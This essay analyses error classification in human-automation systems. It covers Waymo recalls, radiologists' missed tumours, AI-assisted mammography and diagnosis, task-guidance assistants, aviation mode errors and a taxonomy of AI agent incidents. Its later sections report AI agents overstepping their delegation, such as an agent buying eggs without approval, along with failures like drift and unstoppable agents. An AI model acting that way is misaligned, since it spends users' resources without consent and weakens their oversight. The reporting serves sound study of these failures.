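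Waymo's recalls provide evidence for the fourth step. The first of the six discussed here, in May 2025, covered 1,212 driving systems that could steer cars into chains and gates (NHTSA, 2025). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* lists no injuries and gives no cause, so an analyst can't tell whether the software missed the barriers or detected them and responded badly.

The causes are clearer in the next recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its software to keep cars out of the way of buses. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software then wrongly classified some cars as blocking the bus. This resembles a human prediction error followed by a rule-based mistake, since moving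 out of a bus's way is a good rule in other situations. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), so the failure was in its planning rather than its sensing.

Six other cars drove into freeway roadworks in Phoenix in April, and seven did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, by passing between the cones that closed off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the roadworks, so the error could have been in sensing, planning or both.

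Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways starting 11 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. On the same day, it issued a separate recall because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

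The cars detected the school buses and the flood but responded wrongly, which supports IIHS's warning that seeing a hazard is not enough. Few of these errors would appear in crash statistics, because most of the incidents did not end in a collision. The 68 per cent figure also does not cover freeways, where many of the later incidents happened. A designer therefore needs records of near misses and traffic violations as well as crashes.

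Machine errors also spread differently from human ones. One driver's misunderstanding about school buses affects one car, but the fault in Waymo's update affected 3,067. A later update corrected it in all of them within two weeks.

### Three ways to miss a tumour

Radiology has a simpler scheme for errors of perception and judgement. A radiologist who misses a tumour may never have looked at it (a search error), may have looked without noticing anything unusual (a recognition error), or may have noticed it and judged it harmless (a decision error). Recognition errors are most similar to the perceptual errors in HFACS.

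A missed growth looks the same in a radiologist's report whether the cause was a search, recognition or decision error, so researchers use eye-tracking to tell them apart. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978), in *Visual Scanning, Pattern Recognition and Decision-making in Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for small growths. Researchers using this method draw a circle around the missed growth, roughly the size of the area a person can see clearly at once. If the radiologist's gaze never entered the circle, they classify the miss as a search error. If it entered only briefly, they classify the miss as a recognition error. If it stayed there for about a second or more, they assume that the radiologist considered the growth and rejected it, and they classify the miss as a decision error.

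In the 1978 study, about 30 per cent of misses were search errors, 25 per cent were recognition errors and 45 per cent were decision errors. The study was small and covered only one task, so these shares may not hold for mammograms or scans. The split between recognition and decision errors also depends on the chosen time limit. A longer limit would reclassify some decision errors as recognition errors, even if the radiologists did nothing differently.

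People can look directly at something without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) added a picture of a gorilla to a chest scan and asked 24 radiologists to search the scan for lung nodules. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

### What an AI reader can correct

An AI reader analyses the whole image, so neither fatigue nor an earlier finding causes it to skip an area. How much this helps the radiologist depends on the type of error and on what the software displays.

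| Radiologist's error | What could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A mark on the suspicious area | The software misses the tumour too |
| Recognition | A mark that prompts a longer second look | The radiologist glances at the mark and moves on |
| Decision | An estimate of the risk, an earlier image for comparison, or a second reader | The radiologist has already judged the area harmless and does not reconsider |

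If the 1978 shares applied, and marks prevented every search error, half of the recognition errors and no decision errors, the marks would prevent 30 + 12.5 = 42.5 per cent of misses. Decision errors, the largest group, would remain, because in those cases a mark only points to a place where the radiologist has already looked. The designer would do better to improve how the software presents its estimate of risk than to add more marks.

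The fourth step applies here too. False marks take time to check and can lead to unnecessary tests. Radiologists may also rely too heavily on the software, and models make visual errors of their own.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested an AI reader in routine breast cancer screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

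Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused illness, so finding more does not prove that fewer harmful cancers were missed. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 12 per cent lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This met the trial's standard for showing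 that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that screening found, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it.

The results do not show which type of error became rarer. The marks could have reduced search and recognition errors, while the risk scores could have reduced decision errors. A high score might also have made radiologists search more carefully. Radiologists did not find more cancers simply by becoming readier to call women back for tests, because that should also have raised false alarms, which hardly changed.

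Researchers cannot answer this question from interval cancers either, because some were not visible at screening and so were not reading errors. They could instead select earlier mammograms on which a missed cancer was visible and track radiologists' eyes as they read them with no AI, with marks only and with risk scores only. If marks mainly helped radiologists who had never looked at the cancer, and scores mainly helped those who had looked and dismissed it, designers would know which display to improve for each type of error.

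## Building an assistant that notices a user's errors

Software can also leave a task to the person and watch for errors. An assistant for cooking or assembly has to judge the work as it happens, early enough for the person to correct any mistakes.

*Integrative Object and Pose to Task Detection* (Kästner, Eversberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of such an assistant for a workbench. One neural network identified the tools and parts in front of a camera, and another classified the worker's movements. The software moved to the next instruction only when both matched the current one. Thirty people did a nine-step drilling and sawing task, once with written instructions alone and once with the full system. The full system cut the average time by 20 per cent and reduced errors. It added animations and videos as well as error messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much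 the error detection contributed.

### From video to an alert

Assistants that allow more than one order of work need four stages:

1. **Recognise the current step** from the video and the instructions.
2. **Compare it with the permitted sequences**, given what the person has already done.
3. **Judge whether the deviation matters** to the result or to later steps.
4. **Decide whether to speak**, and how insistently.

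An error in the first stage affects all the later ones. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, compared two designs on 58 cooking videos. One used separate models to identify the step, find when it began and ended, and check how the person had done it. The other used a single model for all three tasks. Both divided the videos into steps about equally well, but on actions that failed to achieve their goal, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl, the single model scored 56 per cent and the separate models 38 per cent. The score, F1, falls with both missed errors and false alarms. When the earlier models had identified and located the step correctly, the checking model's score on these actions rose from 38 to 55 per cent. The test videos contained only 19 such actions, so these figures are rough.

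Feldman and colleagues call these actions "slips", but Norman used the word differently. If a cook misread the recipe and poured the water exactly where he intended, they would call it a "slip", but Norman would call it a mistake. "Failed action" would be a clearer name.

### Why the cause matters

In *OntoPret*, Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot and a worker filling kits with parts. The worker passes a bin without taking the part. She may have forgotten it, wrongly believed that this kit did not need it, or skipped it to save time. She may also have been right to leave it, perhaps because someone had already packed it. The camera records the same movement in each case, but the useful response depends on the reason.

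| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | She normally takes the part, and someone has just interrupted her | A short prompt |
| Mistake | She leaves it out of every kit of this type | An explanation of why the kit needs it |
| Violation | She knows the rule and skips the part when work is running late | A warning if it is dangerous, and a look at the schedule |
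| Acceptable change | The part is already there, or a substitute does the same job | None |

A short reminder is enough for a lapse but may not help with a mistake, since the worker still believes her plan is right. An assistant could therefore begin by asking, "Did you mean to leave out the bracket?" If she forgot it, she will probably fetch it. If she believes the kit does not need one, the assistant can use her answer to work out what to explain. A worker cutting corners may not admit it, so past behaviour is better evidence of a violation than her answer.

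*How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) links visible deviations to likely causes, treating a deleted step as a lapse and a badly performed one as a slip. The paper uses these links to insert believable errors into training videos, which is reasonable, but an assistant cannot safely infer the cause from the deviation. One of the nurses described earlier omitted a dose because of a knowledge-based mistake, not a lapse. The paper's test for whether a deviation matters is more useful to an assistant. A deviation counts as an error if, left alone, it would probably change the outcome, remove something a later step needs, or leave the work in a wrong state.

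### What OntoPret defines

OntoPret is an ontology, a formal vocabulary from which software can draw inferences. Ellis and colleagues cite Reason's slips, lapses, mistakes and violations as the basis for its design, but these categories appear only in the paper's discussion. The ontology itself divides behaviour into Task-Oriented, Deviation and Deception (such as bluffing at poker).

In the kit example, the worker's role as assembler sets an expectation that she will take each part. Skipping the bin is a Deviation, and a rule states what follows:

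Deviation ⊑ ∀informs.Contradiction

Under this rule, software could infer from a deviation only that the worker did something unexpected, not whether she forgot the part or left it out on purpose. To distinguish these, a developer would have to add a class for each cause and specify what evidence puts an action in it. The rule also excludes deviations that the machine had predicted, although these could happen, according to a footnote in the paper.

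Ellis and colleagues illustrated OntoPret with the kit and poker examples but did not test it on people. They say it still needs data from each domain and separate reasoning software before it can work in real time.

### How RegulAR works

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RegulAR*, built an assistant for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays text and graphics on the wearer's view. To learn what people needed, they first had six participants either set up a hybrid meeting or make a mug cake. Participants followed fixed instructions in a headset and could ask an AI model for help. The researchers had planted likely points of failure. Participants often stopped to ask "Is this right?" or "Can I move on?" They found it hard to tell which deviations needed correcting, and they wanted brief alerts with more detail on request.

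RegulAR therefore starts by having a language model turn written instructions into a graph. Each step, such as preparing batter, contains small actions, such as adding flour. Links between steps show which ones must come first. At any time *t*, the permitted actions are:

*Eₜ* = {actions not yet done, in steps whose prerequisite steps are all complete}

Every five seconds, a second model receives recent video frames and the state of the graph, and identifies the current action and its status. If the action is not in *Eₜ*, RegulAR reports an omission. A candle maker can secure the wick before melting the wax without triggering an alert, because neither step depends on the other. The model detects the other three types of error directly from the images.

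| RegulAR's category | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The user starts an action before its prerequisites are complete | Send the user back to the earliest missing step |
| Slip | The action does not achieve the expected result | Explain how to correct it before going on |
| Modification | The user does the step in a different way | Recommend the original method if the change affects the result |
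| Addition | The user does something extra | Intervene only if it affects the result |

None of these categories depends on what the user intended. In the later evaluation, the researchers supplied misleading ingredients, such as cocoa powder in place of pepper. When a participant added cocoa to the eggs, RegulAR advised starting again with new eggs. That advice would suit both someone who mistook the cocoa for pepper and someone who chose it as a substitute, but only the second person needs to learn that cocoa is a poor substitute.

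RegulAR also estimates how much an error matters. It gives each affected action a score *r* between 0 and 1, which is the action's importance multiplied by its risk. Importance is the average of two measures: how many later actions depend on this one, and how much of the task remains. The overall impact is:

*I* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…

Two affected actions with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 give an impact of 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A higher impact makes the display more prominent. But ten later actions with scores of only 0.1 also give 0.65, so an unimportant change early in a long recipe could look serious.

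### How well RegulAR worked

Twelve people, mostly in their early twenties, cooked scrambled eggs in a microwave and made a scented candle. They used RegulAR for one task and a baseline with the same AI model but no graph for the other. The researchers compared the reports from both systems with what people had done. The numbers in this table are calculated from the recall (the share of errors found) that Ye and colleagues give.

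| Error type | RegulAR: errors found | RegulAR: false reports | Baseline: errors found | Baseline: false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 16 of 21 | 5 | 12 of 18 | 45 |
| Slip (failed action) | 5 of 7 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Modification | 47 of 59 | 10 | 20 of 30 | 15 |
| Addition | 20 of 22 | 10 | 16 of 16 | 17 |
| Total | 88 of 109 | 26 | 52 of 72 | 81 |

About 77 per cent of RegulAR's error reports were correct, compared with 39 per cent of the baseline's. Most of the difference came from omissions, because the baseline often mistook a harmless change of order for a missing step. Both systems would do worse in practice than these percentages suggest, because the researchers did not score error types where a system had misidentified the action, which happened in 10 per cent of observations with RegulAR and 31 per cent with the baseline.

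The graph can also be wrong. The researchers checked ten graphs by hand and found errors in an average of 3.3 per cent of the links between steps. An incorrect link could cause the same false omission alert every time someone followed the recipe.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated RegulAR higher for recognising errors (6.08 against 4.00) and for explaining how an error would affect later steps (6.25 against 3.92). Ten of the 12 said they would choose it for future tasks. Ratings for useful guidance, lack of disruption and mental demand did not differ significantly. Six people noticed delays, and some alerts came too late to help. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is stronger on how well supported people felt than on how well they recovered from errors.

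### Why most alerts can be false

About 20 per cent of RegulAR's observations in the study's tasks involved an error, partly because the researchers had tampered with the ingredients. Errors may be much rarer in familiar work.

Suppose a person makes an error in 2 per cent of steps, and an assistant detects 90 per cent of errors but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of correct steps. In 1,000 steps there are 20 errors and 980 correct steps. The assistant gives 0.9 × 20 = 18 correct alerts and 0.05 × 980 = 49 false ones, so only 27 per cent of its alerts are right. That share would be much higher if errors were common.

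| Steps with an error | Correct alerts per 1,000 steps | False alerts per 1,000 steps | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

RegulAR's 26 false reports are roughly 6 per cent of the observations without errors. If it kept that rate and still found 81 per cent of errors, it would give about 16 correct alerts and 60 false ones in 1,000 observations with an error rate of 2 per cent.

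Frequent checking makes this worse. The 5 per cent in the example is a rate per step, but an assistant that checks every five seconds makes 12 checks in a one-minute step. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 46 per cent of correct steps would trigger at least one. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) measured this effect in a cooking assistant. False alarms occurred on 7.3 per cent of checks during error-free steps, and 26.5 per cent of those steps had at least one.

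Published accuracy scores can overstate how well a system notices errors. Chen found that a timer that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step, without using the video, beat every published mistake-detection score on one benchmark, because the benchmark accepted any alarm within 15 seconds of a real error. Even an alarm at the right moment may not help the user. When Chen checked by hand 25 of his own system's detections that had been counted as correct, 13 described a different error from the one the person had made.

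### Thresholds, timing and overruling an alert

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the assistant will then miss more errors. *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with its threshold set to allow about one false alarm per ten minutes of correct work. At that setting, the system found 15 per cent of errors in a set of cooking videos and 3 per cent in a set of mixed everyday tasks. At one false alarm per minute, it found 84 per cent of the cooking errors, but rules that used only timing or position in the sequence found up to 83 per cent.

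The right alert threshold depends on how much harm the error would do. In the worked example, 18 correct alerts come with 49 false ones, so the alerts are worthwhile if preventing an error avoids more than 49 ÷ 18 ≈ 2.7 times the harm a false alert does. That is easily true of a missing safety guard but not of a spoon used in place of a fork, so a single threshold would suit one of them badly. False alerts also do more harm when repeated, because people become less likely to act on the next alert.

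When an assistant should report an error depends on the type of error. It should report a dangerous action at once, but it can't be sure that someone has omitted a step until the task ends, because they may still do it. RegulAR waits until the user begins something that depends on the missing step. This avoids many needless prompts, but the prompt comes too late if starting the next action is itself dangerous.

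People may be more willing to accept an assistant's messages if it stays silent most of the time. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes a tutor that stayed silent after 96 per cent of its analyses and sent about four messages per learner. Learners who received messages felt supported rather than interrupted. Mathematics on paper leaves a clearer record than cooking does, so it may be harder to make an assistant for physical work as selective. *Pro²Assist* (2026) reports a 20-person study of an assistant in augmented-reality glasses. Some participants wanted shorter messages, and most of those who did were experienced at the task.

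Users also need a way to overrule an alert. *An Interaction Design Toolkit for Physical Task Guidance* (Caetano, Aponte and Sra, 2024) describes ideas from students' prototypes. One let a piano player dismiss a false error, another let a guitarist dispute a correction, and a third let users choose how often it interrupted them. These were mock-ups, so they illustrate possible designs but don't show whether they work. Participants in the *Sensible Agent* study (2025) suggested that continuing with a task could count as a reply. That would keep their hands free, but someone who continues after a warning may not have noticed it.

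An override does not help someone who trusts a false alert. In the RegulAR study, the baseline system repeatedly prompted one participant to add milk that was already in the eggs, and the mixture ended up too diluted. The false omission alert led to a real error, an example of automation bias. RegulAR's display of completed actions could help, because a user who sees that the milk is not marked as added can correct the record instead of adding more.

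## Classifying the errors people make when they work with AI

When an AI system gives advice and a person decides whether to follow it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance, or disuse |
| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance, or misuse | The person catches the error |

The grid classifies outcomes, and each outcome can have several causes. Suppose a hospital's software recommends 50 mg of a drug for a patient who needs 5 mg, and a pharmacist approves the dose.

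| Type of error | What the pharmacist did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She meant to query the dose but clicked "approve" out of habit | Make approving an unusual dose a different action from approving a routine one, and provide an undo command |
| Perceptual error | She read 50 as 5.0 | Use clearer print, and show where the dose falls in the normal range |
| Rule-based mistake | She followed the rule "it is usually right" and did not check | Show which kinds of case the software gets wrong, and ask for her own dose first in those cases |
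| Knowledge-based mistake | She was new to the software and reasoned that it must have used the patient's kidney results, which it had not | List the data behind each recommendation, and teach staff what the software leaves out |

A general warning that AI makes mistakes might help with the two mistakes, but it would not stop a habitual click or make a number easier to read. The rule-based mistake is hard to prevent because the rule usually works. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, a pharmacist who always accepts its advice may do better than she would alone. But the errors may be concentrated in one group of patients, such as children, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

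If the pharmacist instead knew that she had to calculate the dose herself but skipped this to save time, she committed a violation, and her manager should look at her workload. If she made every required check and nothing she could see revealed the problem, she may have made no error.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it can lead people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag. The term describes a pattern of behaviour, not its cause. In one randomised experiment described in the report, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Making corrections easier would reduce the effort but would not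 change anyone's opinion of AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model that cited sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They answered each question alone, saw the model's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could then revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

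Someone who gives the same wrong answer as an AI system may have reached it independently, but these physicians had recorded a first answer, so the researchers could see when the advice had made a difference. The table covers only cases in which either the physician's first answer or the model's advice was right, but not both.

| Situation | Physician thought a source supported the model | Physician thought no source did |
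|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. In 15 of the 17, they thought a source supported the model. These look like rule-based mistakes, with a rule such as "if a source backs the answer, accept it". The rule was good on the whole, since the model was right on 93 per cent of questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting source, and on 66 per cent of the others. Removing the citations would therefore be a poor remedy. It might be better to keep them and also show the best evidence against the answer.

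However, Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so being persuaded could have shaped their judgement of the sources, rather than the reverse. The groups of 23 and 25 cases are also small. Judging from the figures, the other six harmful changes happened when the model was right, so they were not automation bias, and some may have been slips.

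Training does not make people immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

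| Measure | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the effect was probably larger in the cases with flawed advice.

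The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also had no group without AI advice, so it does not establish whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than working alone. The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but some physicians may have checked the advice and found it plausible, which would be an error of reasoning rather than a failure to check.

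Experience seems to partly protect people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

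The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of its label. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, and telling people that the advice came from a machine would not remove it.

Estimates of how often people adopt wrong advice also depend on what researchers count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent of those made with AI. The 17 cases in the dermatology study are 35 per cent of the cases in which the physician was right and the model wrong, but 2.3 per cent of all 736 decisions. A share of all decisions is useful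 for estimating total harm, but it is a poor measure of how well people resist wrong advice, because it would fall if the AI became more accurate, even if people checked no more carefully.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

People can also make errors because they misjudge what state a system is in. A text editor with several modes switches only when the user switches it, but aircraft automation can change mode without a direct instruction and then carry out a long series of actions. Woods and colleagues, including Nadine Sarter, who studied how pilots work with such systems, describe two accidents that illustrate the problem.

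Before an airliner crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, a pilot appears to have entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in a different mode, in which "33" set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The crew had less than a minute to notice. In some highly automated aircraft, pilots enter both kinds of target on the same display, where they look almost identical.

Norman classed mode errors as slips, but Woods and colleagues find this problematic. A pilot who makes a mode error does what he intended but is wrong about the state of the aircraft. An analyst can't classify the error without knowing why he was wrong. He may have forgotten which mode he had selected (a lapse), misread the label (a perceptual error), or misunderstood how the modes worked (a mistake).

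In the other accident, at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot may not have known that the mode had changed. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected before, selecting a lower one also switched the automation to open descent, a mode that controls speed by raising or lowering the nose instead of adjusting the engines. The aircraft could not keep both its speed and its path to the runway, and it sank too low. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, with the engines at idle. There were at least five ways to activate open descent, three of which did not involve selecting it.

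Sarter and Woods call events like this automation surprises, because the system does something its operators did not expect and seems to be acting on its own. The operators may then err by omission, failing to step in when they have no reason to think they need to.

Designers can remove unnecessary modes, draw attention to each mode change, show what the system will do next, and keep a visible history of instructions. They could also require the whole crew to agree to every change. That would keep people informed but bring back some of the work the automation was meant to take away.

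The category that investigators choose affects how widely they look for a remedy. Before the Strasbourg crash, pilots had confused the same two descent modes in one incident at British Airways and two at another airline. Some British Airways training captains had begun teaching pilots to avoid that particular confusion. Classifying the incidents as mode errors would have given the industry a reason to check the other modes.

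AI assistants that can both answer questions and take actions can surprise users in similar ways. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If it had clearly signaled that it was moving from searching to buying, and paused for approval, he could have stopped it.

### Looking for errors before a system is in use

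Designers do not have to wait for accidents to find out where people might go wrong. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps:

1. **Draw the activity.** Show what the person and the machine each do, in separate lanes. Each observes, interprets, decides and acts.
2. **Mark every exchange**, meaning each point where information or an instruction passes between them.
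3. **Apply general failure modes** to each exchange. For the person, these are misuse, disuse and abuse. For the machine, they concern accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness.
4. **Make them specific** to the task.
5. **Trace each failure** back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Their example is an imaginary air traffic control tower where an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to let it land earlier. In the example, an AI system recommends where to fit the aircraft into the landing sequence, and the controller either accepts the recommendation or uses a different plan.

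In the exchange where the controller sees the recommendation, the general failure "output is unstable" takes the specific form "the recommended sequence is changing frequently". Another failure is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. The controller could then ignore the system in future (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse). Possible causes of this failure are small input changes and data at the edge of what the system was designed for. The proposed remedies include a warning near that edge, training, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance.

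The method is useful because it connects a fault in the machine to a probable human response. But "misuse" is as broad as the over-reliance cell in the grid. An analyst could add the types of human error as a further set of failure modes, since Larwood and colleagues encourage others to extend their list. For example, if the sequence changes just as a controller clicks "accept", the controller may approve a plan they have not seen. The display could prevent this by freezing for a moment before each approval. The example is only an illustration, so it does not show whether different analysts would find the same failures or whether those failures would occur.

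*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) offers a more detailed checklist, with 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Three design projects have tried it on AI assistants. One directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments, another suggests airports when a flight has to divert, and the third recommends the order of landings and take-offs to a tower controller. Kirwan concludes from these trials that the requirements suit different designs and that project teams accept them, but this does not yet show that the requirements prevent errors.

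The prototypes show causes of over-reliance that are missing from the pharmacist example. The tower assistant carries out its recommended sequence if the controller does nothing for a short time. A controller who means to review the sequence but forgets after an interruption has therefore accepted it through a lapse. Requiring active approval would prevent this but give the controller more work.

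The airport assistant takes less than a minute to identify up to three options, a task that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. Pilots can question its choices and compare them with their own experience. Kirwan warns that future pilots who have never flown without AI support may lack that experience.

Kirwan also argues that HFACS will probably need new terms for human-AI interaction. Failing to check automation is already called "complacency", but he calls that term a catch-all, and nobody can predict from a system's design when complacency will occur. He suggests simulations that last months instead of days, so researchers can watch habits develop.

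### Classifying the interaction

In their 2026 taxonomy, Wang and colleagues instead classify what went wrong between people and AI systems. They use evidence from published reports and avoid inferring intentions or mental states.

The researchers started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. Searches for agent products, tags and words in titles found 979 candidates, including 29 duplicates. The researchers read the sources for the remaining 950 and excluded 255, for example because no agent was involved or nothing had failed. This left 695 incidents. In a sample of 280 records that the searches had not returned, they found 23 more relevant incidents, none of which needed a new category. At that rate, the searches missed roughly 230 relevant incidents in total.

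Two researchers wrote short descriptions of what had broken down in 200 incidents. The team grouped the descriptions into categories and revised the categories more than sixteen times. The two researchers then coded 139 incidents separately to test their agreement and divided the remaining 556 between them.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent did more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 0.89 |
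| Unclear provenance | Users could not tell where information came from, or whether anyone had checked it | 224 | 0.92 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it had an effect | 152 | 0.80 |
| Unclear agent role | Users did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 0.93 |
| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 0.85 |
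| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 0.91 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moved away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 56 | 0.74 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users came to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks | 54 | 0.81 |
| Overextension of authority | Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 0.89 |
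| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person did not work | 42 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | Those affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 0.79 |
| Limited visibility | Users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do | 38 | 0.85 |

The counts add up to 1,142 because an incident can have several codes. They describe which failures people reported publicly, not how common each one is. The databases probably over-represent severe harm and English-language news, and they rarely include errors that an organisation caught internally.

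About two-thirds of the incidents (453) involved low autonomy, where the user took part in each step, as with most chatbots. All 12 modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, but 54 of the 60 cases with no time to intervene involved high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation sets up the system, not just on the model.

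The agreement figures are high, especially next to those for skill-based and decision errors in Ergai's test of HFACS. But Ergai's coders had only just learned the scheme, whereas the two researchers here had helped to write the definitions. Some figures also depend on very few cases. Limited visibility applies to 5.5 per cent of the incidents, so a sample of 139 would contain about eight. Other people would need to code the same incidents to show that the definitions work for coders who did not help to write them.

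### Coding the person or the interaction

Classifying errors without reference to mental states has a clear advantage when the only evidence is a news story. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to the Australian government that contained invented academic references and a made-up court quotation. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. A coder can tell from this account that the failure went undetected before publication, without knowing what anyone at Deloitte was thinking.

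However, Deloitte cannot tell from the code how to prevent a repeat. Its staff may have believed that the software could not invent a reference, in which case they needed to learn how it works. They may have planned to check the references and forgotten, in which case a compulsory check before delivery would help. Or they may have knowingly skipped the check to meet a deadline, which would be a problem for their managers to address. Only interviews or records of their work could show which explanation is right.

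The taxonomy also relies partly on people's beliefs. "Boundary violation", its most common category, depends on what users understood they had delegated, and "unclear agent role" depends on what they knew. Coders must infer both from users' reported words. Even if a user gave a vague instruction or misunderstood what the agent could do, coders still assign the fault to what the agent did.

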